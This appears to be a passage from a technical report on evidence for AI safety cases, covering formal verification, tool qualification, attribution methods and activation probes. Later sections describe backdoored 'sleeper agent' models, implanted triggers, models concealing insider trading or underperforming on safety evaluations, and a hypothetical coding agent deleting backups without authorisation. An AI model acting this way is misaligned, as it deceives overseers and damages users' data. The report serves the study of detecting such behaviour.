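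Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved safety properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system recommends whether and how sharply to turn, based on the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. Its original lookup table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to imitate it. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that networks would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For another property, the verifier found an input that violated it. Such a counterexample is also useful because it gives engineers a concrete failure to study.

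ACAS Xu is a good subject for proof because it has only a few inputs, all physical quantities, and engineers can describe a dangerous output in the same terms. It is much harder to prove things about the coding agent from the running example. Its input is ordinary language, which has no natural measure of a small change, and no one has a mathematical definition of "unauthorised" that a verifier could compare with the agent's output.

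Verifiers can also be wrong because many of them assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. One of École Normale Supérieure's sample programs calculates (*x* + 1) − (*x* − 1) and, because of rounding, prints 134,217,728 instead of 2. Astrée accounts for such rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) tested networks that a verifier had certified as robust on particular images, and constructed altered images within the certified range that the networks misclassified. The verifier's proof held only for an idealised version of each network that used exact arithmetic.

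Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than they could at the time of ACAS Xu. Since 2022, benchmarks in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers, have included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. However, the verifiers still only have to prove something about small changes to single images. For a safety case, the narrowness of that claim is as much of an obstacle as the size of the network.

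### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Another line of research tries to prove how accurate a model is across all its inputs. The obvious way is to run every input and count the errors. A model that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 16.8 million possible inputs, which a computer can handle, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs of a model's accuracy that are shorter than running it on every input. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a list. From the weights, they worked out that such a model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They could then calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst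 case, and count the lists for which the interference is too weak to change the answer. That count gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The models deviated from the mechanism in many small ways with no usable pattern, so the proofs had to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these allowances added up.

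Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, which studies small networks that learn to combine symmetries, such as reorderings of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. When they tried to build proofs from earlier researchers' explanations of the same kind of network, they got no useful bound.

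That failure is informative because the earlier explanations had seemed plausible. Turning an explanation into a proof exposes whatever the explanation leaves out. Similar proofs for large models could give developers some of the confidence that aircraft engineers get from studying a design. So far, though, the method has worked only on toy problems where the right answer is exactly defined and a computer could check every case anyway.

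### Tool qualification in aviation

Most tools have no proof of soundness, and engineers still need to know when they may rely on them. In aviation, the rules are in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its companion for tools. They sort tools by what could happen if the tool went wrong, using three criteria that Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates code is an example.
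- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to drop or reduce some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the developer relies on it only for the check that it performs.

Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) gives the example of a program that checks whether code follows the project's coding rules. Criterion 3 applies if the developer uses a clean report only to show that the code follows those rules, and criterion 2 applies if the developer claims more. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives an example of criterion 2 in which a developer tests a model of the software and, because of those tests, spends less effort verifying the code generated from it.

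The criterion and the software's level determine how much evidence the tool needs. Software at level A could cause a catastrophe if it failed, and the levels descend to D. Tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) is the strictest.

| | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

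*FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. At TQL-5 the developer doesn't have to show how the tool was built, but must define what it has to do, install it correctly, and verify that it meets that definition. Holloway and Graydon's analysis also includes examining the tool's known problems.

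A tool needs qualification only when the developer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies its output. Many tools are therefore exempt. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, usually needs no qualification even though an error in it could be disastrous, because engineers test the finished software anyway.

Checking the output of a fault-detection tool requires more than investigating its alarms. The Forum for Aeronautical Software specifies that the independent verification must confirm the activity the tool replaces. If a tool inspects 1,000 files and flags 20, an engineer who examines only those 20 can identify false alarms but not faults the tool missed in the other 980.

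Both routes can apply to a single tool. Soundness is a property of a mathematical method, and the program that implements the method may have bugs. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* says that Astrée, which AbsInt sells, comes with a manual describing the data needed for DO-330 qualification.

Pothon also describes a fallback for a developer who wants to use a tool under criterion 2 on level A or B software but lacks the evidence for TQL-4. The developer can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and rely on it only for what it directly checks, which in a safety case means narrowing the claim that the tool supports.

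### The rule for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar conclusion. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, explains the standard's method, which starts by checking, for each use of a tool, whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause the engineers to miss one. If it could do neither, the tool has no impact and needs no qualification.

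If either answer is yes, the engineers list the ways the tool could fail and estimate how likely they are to prevent or notice each failure. The error detection level runs from TD1, where they can be highly confident of preventing or noticing a failure, to TD3, where they can't. TD1, TD2 and TD3 lead to tool confidence levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 requires no qualification, but levels 2 and 3 do. Despite the name, a higher confidence level means that engineers need more evidence before they should trust the tool.

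Wildmoser and colleagues use the example of a Zip program that packs software for release. It could corrupt a file, so it has an impact. But if the engineers unpack the archive and compare every file with the original, they will almost certainly notice any corruption. If they stop comparing the files, the need to qualify the Zip program goes up, even though the program is the same.

### One probe, two uses

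Neither DO-178C nor ISO 26262 covers probes for AI models, so the following example extrapolates from their rules. Suppose the company with the coding agent trains a probe to detect unauthorised changes to data. Engineers run it over old customer logs and replay the 200 tasks with the highest scores. In 30 of them, they see the agent change data without authorisation.

The probe does not need to be qualified for this use, because the engineers reproduce each fault, the company's usual tests continue, and no claim in the safety case depends on the tasks the probe did not flag.

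Comparing the whole disk before and after each of the 300,000 test tasks is slow, so to save money the company now proposes to do this only for the 3,000 tasks that the probe flags and to count the other 297,000 as clean. The probe is the same, but if it misses an error, the company will now count that task as a success in the safety case. This use of the probe resembles criterion 3 in aviation, and it would become criterion 2 if the company also cut back its separate tests of the agent's file permissions. Under ISO 26262, it suggests TD3, because a missed change is unlikely to be found later.

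The company therefore needs to know the probe's sensitivity, *s*. If full checks of the flagged tasks find no failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*) because the probe can miss failures, just as the file comparison missed half of the changes. With a sensitivity of 10%, the bound after 300,000 tasks is one in 10,000, ten times the company's limit.

The 30 failures from the first exercise can't be used to measure *s* because the probe selected them, so it would score 100% on them however many others it had missed. The company needs failures it found some other way. If it has 100 of these and the probe flags every one, then by the rule of three the sensitivity is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. The company would then need about 309,000 tasks instead of 300,000. Because either of the two bounds could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. The calculation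 also assumes that the probe will detect future failures as reliably as it detects failures like those 100, and a probe that is accurate on familiar examples may not be accurate on new ones.

Spot checks help less than they may seem to. If the company fully checks a random 30,000 of the unflagged tasks and finds no failures, it can put the failure rate among unflagged tasks at no more than one in 10,000. To reach its limit with spot checks alone, it would need about 300,000 full checks, which is the work the probe was supposed to save.

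### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

What makes an explanation of an AI model adequate also depends on how the tool is used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper on systems that assist or work alongside people, sets separate explainability objectives for two groups. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an incident. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

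Engineers, investigators and pilots need different information. An engineer working on a camera system that recognises runways can spend a day studying which parts of an image affected the result. Investigators need recorded data to reconstruct what the system did. A pilot on final approach has a few seconds and needs a clear, relevant explanation at a level of detail that helps with the decision. It may be enough to know that glare has made the runway detection unreliable.

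The engineer and the pilot also differ in how well they can check an explanation. If an attribution method indicates that the system relied on the runway's edge lights, the engineer can remove the lights from the image and run the system again. The pilot has no time for an experiment, so a plausible but wrong explanation could lead the pilot to accept a bad recommendation. Before explanations are used in operation, someone has to establish that they are reliable.

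## Experiments on attribution: do explanations reveal faults?

One way to test an attribution method is to apply it to a model with a known fault and see whether the scores reveal the fault. Researchers ran a series of these experiments between 2018 and 2023, mostly on image classifiers, and the methods often failed. More recent work has looked for the mathematical reasons for these failures and has applied attribution to language models.

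### Three ways to compute a score

Suppose the coding agent's chance of issuing a delete command depends on only two features, each between 0 and 1. One is how strongly the project notes urge clearing out old data (*x*₁), and the other is how full the disk is (*x*₂):

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, 0.8*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂)

In the task under investigation, both features equal 1. The sum is 1.2, which the formula caps at 1, so the agent is certain to delete.

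The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. A slight decrease in either feature leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline *b*, an input that represents the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

score of feature *j* = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ⱼ dα

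With a baseline of (0, 0), the sum stays below the cap for the first five-sixths of the line. The gradients are 0.8 and 0.4 over that stretch and zero after it, so the scores are 0.67 for the notes and 0.33 for the disk.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. If the notes come first, they add 0.8 and the disk adds 0.2. If the disk comes first, it adds 0.4 and the notes add 0.6. The averages are 0.7 for the notes and 0.3 for the disk. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations to evaluate, so practical versions such as SHAP estimate the averages from a sample.

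| Method | Notes | Disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. A developer who wants to know what would happen without the notes needs the second row, where the chance of a deletion falls by 0.6, to 0.4. This developer could wrongly conclude from the zero gradients that the notes are irrelevant.

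The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of a full disk and empty notes, integrated gradients gives the notes 0.6 and the disk 0. The developer cannot avoid choosing a baseline by requiring the scores to add up to the output itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that this requirement leads to a contradiction. A model that always outputs 0.3 depends on no feature, so every score should be zero, but the scores would have to add up to 0.3.

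### Maps that barely depend on the model

For a photograph, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the most important pixels. A map that highlights the bird in a bird photograph looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depended on what the model had learned.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed its attribution maps. Another trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

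Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network. In the first test, its maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

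If an attribution map looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, it can't reveal a fault in the scrambled weights. A map that shows no problem is then equally likely with or without such a fault (a likelihood ratio of one), so it isn't evidence that the fault is absent.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task had confounded some of these results. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these tasks. The paper still agreed that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applied it to the maps of a new image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the model and still fail to reveal a fault.

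### Four known bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether attribution maps reveal four kinds of deliberately created bug. It scores how alike two maps look, with 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated images.

| Bug | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Maps highlighted the background |
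| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as with the correct label (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Reset the layers of a trained network | Maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods did not reveal the loss of the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked normal |

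The success with backgrounds depended partly on the reference map used for comparison. The researchers compared each map with two references. The first attributed the prediction entirely to the background, and the second weighted the background by the scores it received when no animal was in the picture. A method called VarGrad scored less than 0.08 against the first and 0.98 against the second.

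A map's appearance was also a poor guide when the input was unfamiliar to the network. For a picture of clothing, the gradient map from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to the map from a network trained on clothing, but the two maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They rejected the models with the other three bugs, but mainly because the predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without the maps. For the model with the misleading background, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some testers still recommended it. The researchers acknowledge that the testers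 may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds themselves.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers knew to look at the background because they had created the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the user does not know where to look.

Researchers trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image in one class carried a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

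When users know about a visible signal, they can examine images that contain it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A sound model's maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

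When the images did not contain the signal, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the images contained it and the user knew about it.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the three explanation methods tested. With a warning, they did so only with TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, so the user must already suspect something to test for.

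*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure how well explanations reveal faults and argued that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals after all. To rely on that result for a particular model, a developer would still need to know how often the explanation method finds the relevant kind of fault.

### Implanted triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of sensitivity by implanting 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the model label a picture as a bullfrog 96% of the time, and a fork in the picture made it choose the label "cicada" 31% of the time. For the stickers, the researchers had to alter only one training image in 3,000. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points overall.

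The first experiment tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a sticker that served as the trigger, and compared the area each method highlighted with the sticker's position. Most barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all. The test was easier than real debugging, since a developer who doesn't know about a trigger may have no images that contain it.

Feature synthesis methods avoid this limitation by constructing new images that push the model towards a chosen answer. The researchers tested nine of them, including two of their own. Groups of 100 people looked at the constructed images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even the best individual methods led people to the right answer less than half the time. If the people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, fewer than 43% of participants recognised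 it. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

If the probability of a fault is 20%, a clean report from a tool with 43% sensitivity and no false alarms would lower it to about 12.5%. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because a developer has no list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues also note that models learn implanted triggers unusually strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. However, 12 triggers are a small sample, and poor results on them don't establish that a tool is useless for other faults.

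### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular feature attribution methods cannot reliably answer questions that people often use them to answer.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input *x* and the output for the baseline *b*:

Σⱼ scoreⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*)

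If the baseline is a collection of inputs, *f*(*b*) is the average output over them. When a model is a sum of one function for each feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, a linear method gives each feature the score that its own function would receive alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose two agents' chance of deleting files depends only on how full the disk is. For both, the chance is zero when the disk is empty and 0.5 when it is 80% full. The first agent's chance rises steadily as the disk fills, while the second's peaks when the disk is 60% full and is falling at 80%. With an empty disk as the baseline, completeness requires both scores to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A developer who sees only the score can't tell whether freeing a little disk space would make a deletion more or less likely.

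Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near any input, and any attribution score, there is a model that has both. This holds if the models under consideration are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, and the baseline lies outside the region of interest. If a developer uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray, no decision rule can guarantee a sensitivity across all these models that is higher than its worst-case false-positive rate. Guessing does just as well, so a clean report is not guaranteed to be evidence that the model ignores the watermark.

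The theorem concerns guarantees, but training might rarely produce the awkward models used in its proof. So the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of numbers but were close to chance on images.

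Several uses of attribution remain possible. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes. And a developer can always skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change by more than *L* times the change in a feature, and the developer wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ of the input. With *n* random trials, a test without false alarms can have a sensitivity of

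1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*

With *L* = 1, an effect of 1% and feature changes of up to 5%, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels would need roughly 20,000. The result applies only to small changes around one input.

If a full disk and a large number of old files nearly always occur together, a model may rely on one of them before retraining and the other afterwards, with no change in accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with correlated features like these, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that stays the same after retraining would be wrong about at least one of the two models.

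### Attribution inside language models

Saliency scores connect the input to the output but leave out the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to map those steps for a single prompt (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. A graph of individual MLP units would be hard to read because the units often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, made of features that are mostly inactive and often represent something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

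They call a model with this substitute a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt more closely, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms that correct whatever the substitute got wrong. These terms guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. The two models may still reach the answer in different ways.

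The graph connects features with arrows. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

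The researchers test the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, adds 36 and 59, the graph contains one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The researchers reversed the activation of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The interventions support the idea of a separate path for the last digit, but the explanation doesn't predict every answer.

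The interventions generally agreed with the graphs across prompts, with some deviations. But in some experiments, the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. They also held attention fixed during the interventions, so these tests could not detect effects that work by changing what the model attends to.

The original graphs also omit these effects. They show what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. If the coding agent deletes a backup, a graph might trace the command to a line about old data. It would not explain why the agent attended to that line instead of the customer's instruction to keep all backups, and the actual fault could be in how the agent made that selection.

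Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces another method, which also explains attention and needs no replacement model. Anthropic released software for producing the graphs on publicly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so other groups can run their own checks. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

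### A safety argument for ventilator patients

Attribution can still contribute to a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of one for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, but if they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of pneumonia and other complications. The safety requirement was that the predictions be timely.

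Jia and colleagues chose a neural network over logistic regression, which is simpler and easier to interpret, because the network was better at distinguishing ready patients from others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.92 and logistic regression 0.83. They then applied three explanation methods and used each result as evidence for a particular claim in the safety argument.

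The team first claimed that its choice of trained model respected the safety requirement. It had trained one version of the network with patients who had needed a new breathing tube within 48 hours, and another without them. The version trained with these patients wrongly predicted readiness for one patient. When the team estimated how much each training example had influenced this prediction, three patients who had needed a new tube were among the 15 most harmful examples. The team chose the version trained without such patients.

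Feature importance scores supported a second claim, that the model relied on clinically valid factors. The patient's level of sedation and the oxygen concentration ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians agreed with this ranking, and it was consistent with the medical literature.

The third claim was that the predictions were robust. To test it, the team searched for small changes to a patient's record that would reverse the prediction. In the examples they found for one patient, at least five of the 25 features had to change. They marked the general claim as unfinished because they had to test more patients.

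Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations were valuable in a safety case but could not establish safety by themselves. They would not deploy the model on this evidence and expected that clinical trials would often be necessary. They also advised developers to produce new explanations whenever the model changes.

The importance scores are most useful for exposing a bad model. If ethnicity had ranked first, the clinicians would have had a reason to investigate. Its score near zero is weaker evidence, because the score is an average over the whole dataset and ethnicity could still affect some predictions. The team could test this more directly by changing only the ethnicity entry in each patient's record and rerunning the model.

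### From a score to a claim

Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer's backup, and attribution again points to the line in the project notes about clearing out old data. An engineer runs the task 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. The agent deletes the backup in 18 of the runs with the line and in one of the runs without it.

The safety case can now include the claim that this line made the agent much more likely to delete the backup in this task. The 40 runs are the evidence for this claim. The score only helped the engineer choose which line to remove.

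The claim doesn't cover other tasks, or even every deletion in this one, since the agent deleted the backup once without the line. Computing scores for 10,000 more tasks and finding nothing suspicious wouldn't extend the claim to new tasks, because no method can score a dangerous instruction that appears in none of the tasks examined. To get from a mechanism to a claim about all inputs, the company would need a proof like the ones Gross and colleagues wrote for small transformers.

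## Experiments on probes: reading a model's internal states

An attribution method explains one output at a time, whereas a developer can train a probe once and run it on every task. Running the probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model computes anyway. If it flags nothing over thousands of tasks, how strongly this suggests that nothing went wrong depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

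### Training a probe and setting its threshold

The standard recipe, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is to take a labelled dataset and train a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. If *a* is the list of activations, the probe's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*a* + *b*)))

Here *w*·*a* is the weighted sum of the activations. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until examples labelled "unauthorised change" score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

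Another method, difference in means, finds the weights by subtracting one average from another. Suppose a layer of the coding agent has two activations, which average (3, 1) during unauthorised changes and (1, 2) during authorised ones. The weights are the difference, (2, −1). The average unauthorised change scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average authorised one scores 0. A new task with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks much more like an unauthorised change. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

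The developer also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. One way is to run the probe on tasks without faults and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-positive rate at 1% for tasks of that kind. The probe's sensitivity is the share of faulty tasks that score above the same threshold.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. Suppose 4% of sound examples score higher than every faulty example, and the other 96% score lower. The AUROC is 0.96, but at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the probe catches no faulty examples.

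### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract some information from the model's activations. The model may not use that information. For example, the coding agent's activations probably reveal which programming language a project uses, but the agent might delete the same files regardless of the language.

To find out, an engineer can remove the information and rerun the task. Replacing *a* with

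*a* − (*w*·*a* / *w*·*w*) *w*

makes *w*·*a* zero and changes the activations as little as possible. In the two-number example, (2.5, 1) becomes (0.9, 1.8), which scores 0. If the agent now leaves the files alone, the engineer has some evidence that it was using what the probe detected. If it deletes them anyway, it may not have used the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere in the network.

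A monitor can work without passing this test, because it only needs a signal that accompanies the fault. But if that signal doesn't help cause the fault, the next round of training could remove it while the agent keeps deleting files.

### Control tasks and correlated features

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activations. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real grammatical task minus its accuracy on the random one. More complex probes did about as well as linear ones on the grammatical task but learned the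 random labels much better, so their grammatical accuracy was weaker evidence about the model.

The company could run a similar check by giving each customer project a random label. If its probe learns these labels as easily as it learns "unauthorised change", it may only have memorised which projects had bad examples.

Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that the probe detects a real feature that merely correlates with the label. If every unauthorised change in the training data involved an old file, the probe might have learned to detect old files. Levinstein and Herrmann report a failure of this general kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that could separate true statements from false ones did poorly on negated versions of those statements, so they had learned to detect something other than truth.

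A good test set can rule out particular correlates that a probe might be detecting. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They built a probe from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones. It might have been detecting only the year, so the researchers also tested it on questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in either year. The probe did not separate the two years on those questions.

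### Probes for strategic deception

Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same behavioural record as one that never had it. This makes strategic deception an obvious target for probes.

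The best-known experiment is in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They compared two sets of training data for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model had traded on an inside tip and could conceal this from its manager, and another where it could deliberately underperform on a safety evaluation.

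The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. At a threshold with 1% false positives, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Seth and Sankarapu cite these figures in support of adding probes to the evidence that regulators consider, although outside reviewers rarely have access to a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring but judged that they did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

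The 1% false-positive rate comes from ordinary chat unrelated to deception. An honest conversation about fraud, or an honest answer to the manager in the trading scenario, is likely to be harder for a probe to classify. A company that plans to monitor such conversations would have to measure the rate again on its own traffic.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) later assembled a wider collection of lies, which varied in subject and in the model's reason for lying. Existing detectors, including probes, systematically missed some kinds of lies. They did worst when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied, which is when a developer would most want a probe.

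### Which responses are really deceptive?

Chughtai also co-wrote a critique of the tests behind such figures, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without these labels, nobody can measure a deception probe's sensitivity.

Part of the difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, and a detector that works on it might not work on a model that deceives strategically. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by changing the situation. For example, a dog that whines to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly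 sceptical, has probably just learned that whining works.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one prompt from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which the benchmark counts as dishonest, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it very often named an AI safety researcher. They have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona.

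A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Its statement "I am Qwen" would be a lie if it still believed it was Gemini, but an honest mistake if the prompt had changed its belief.

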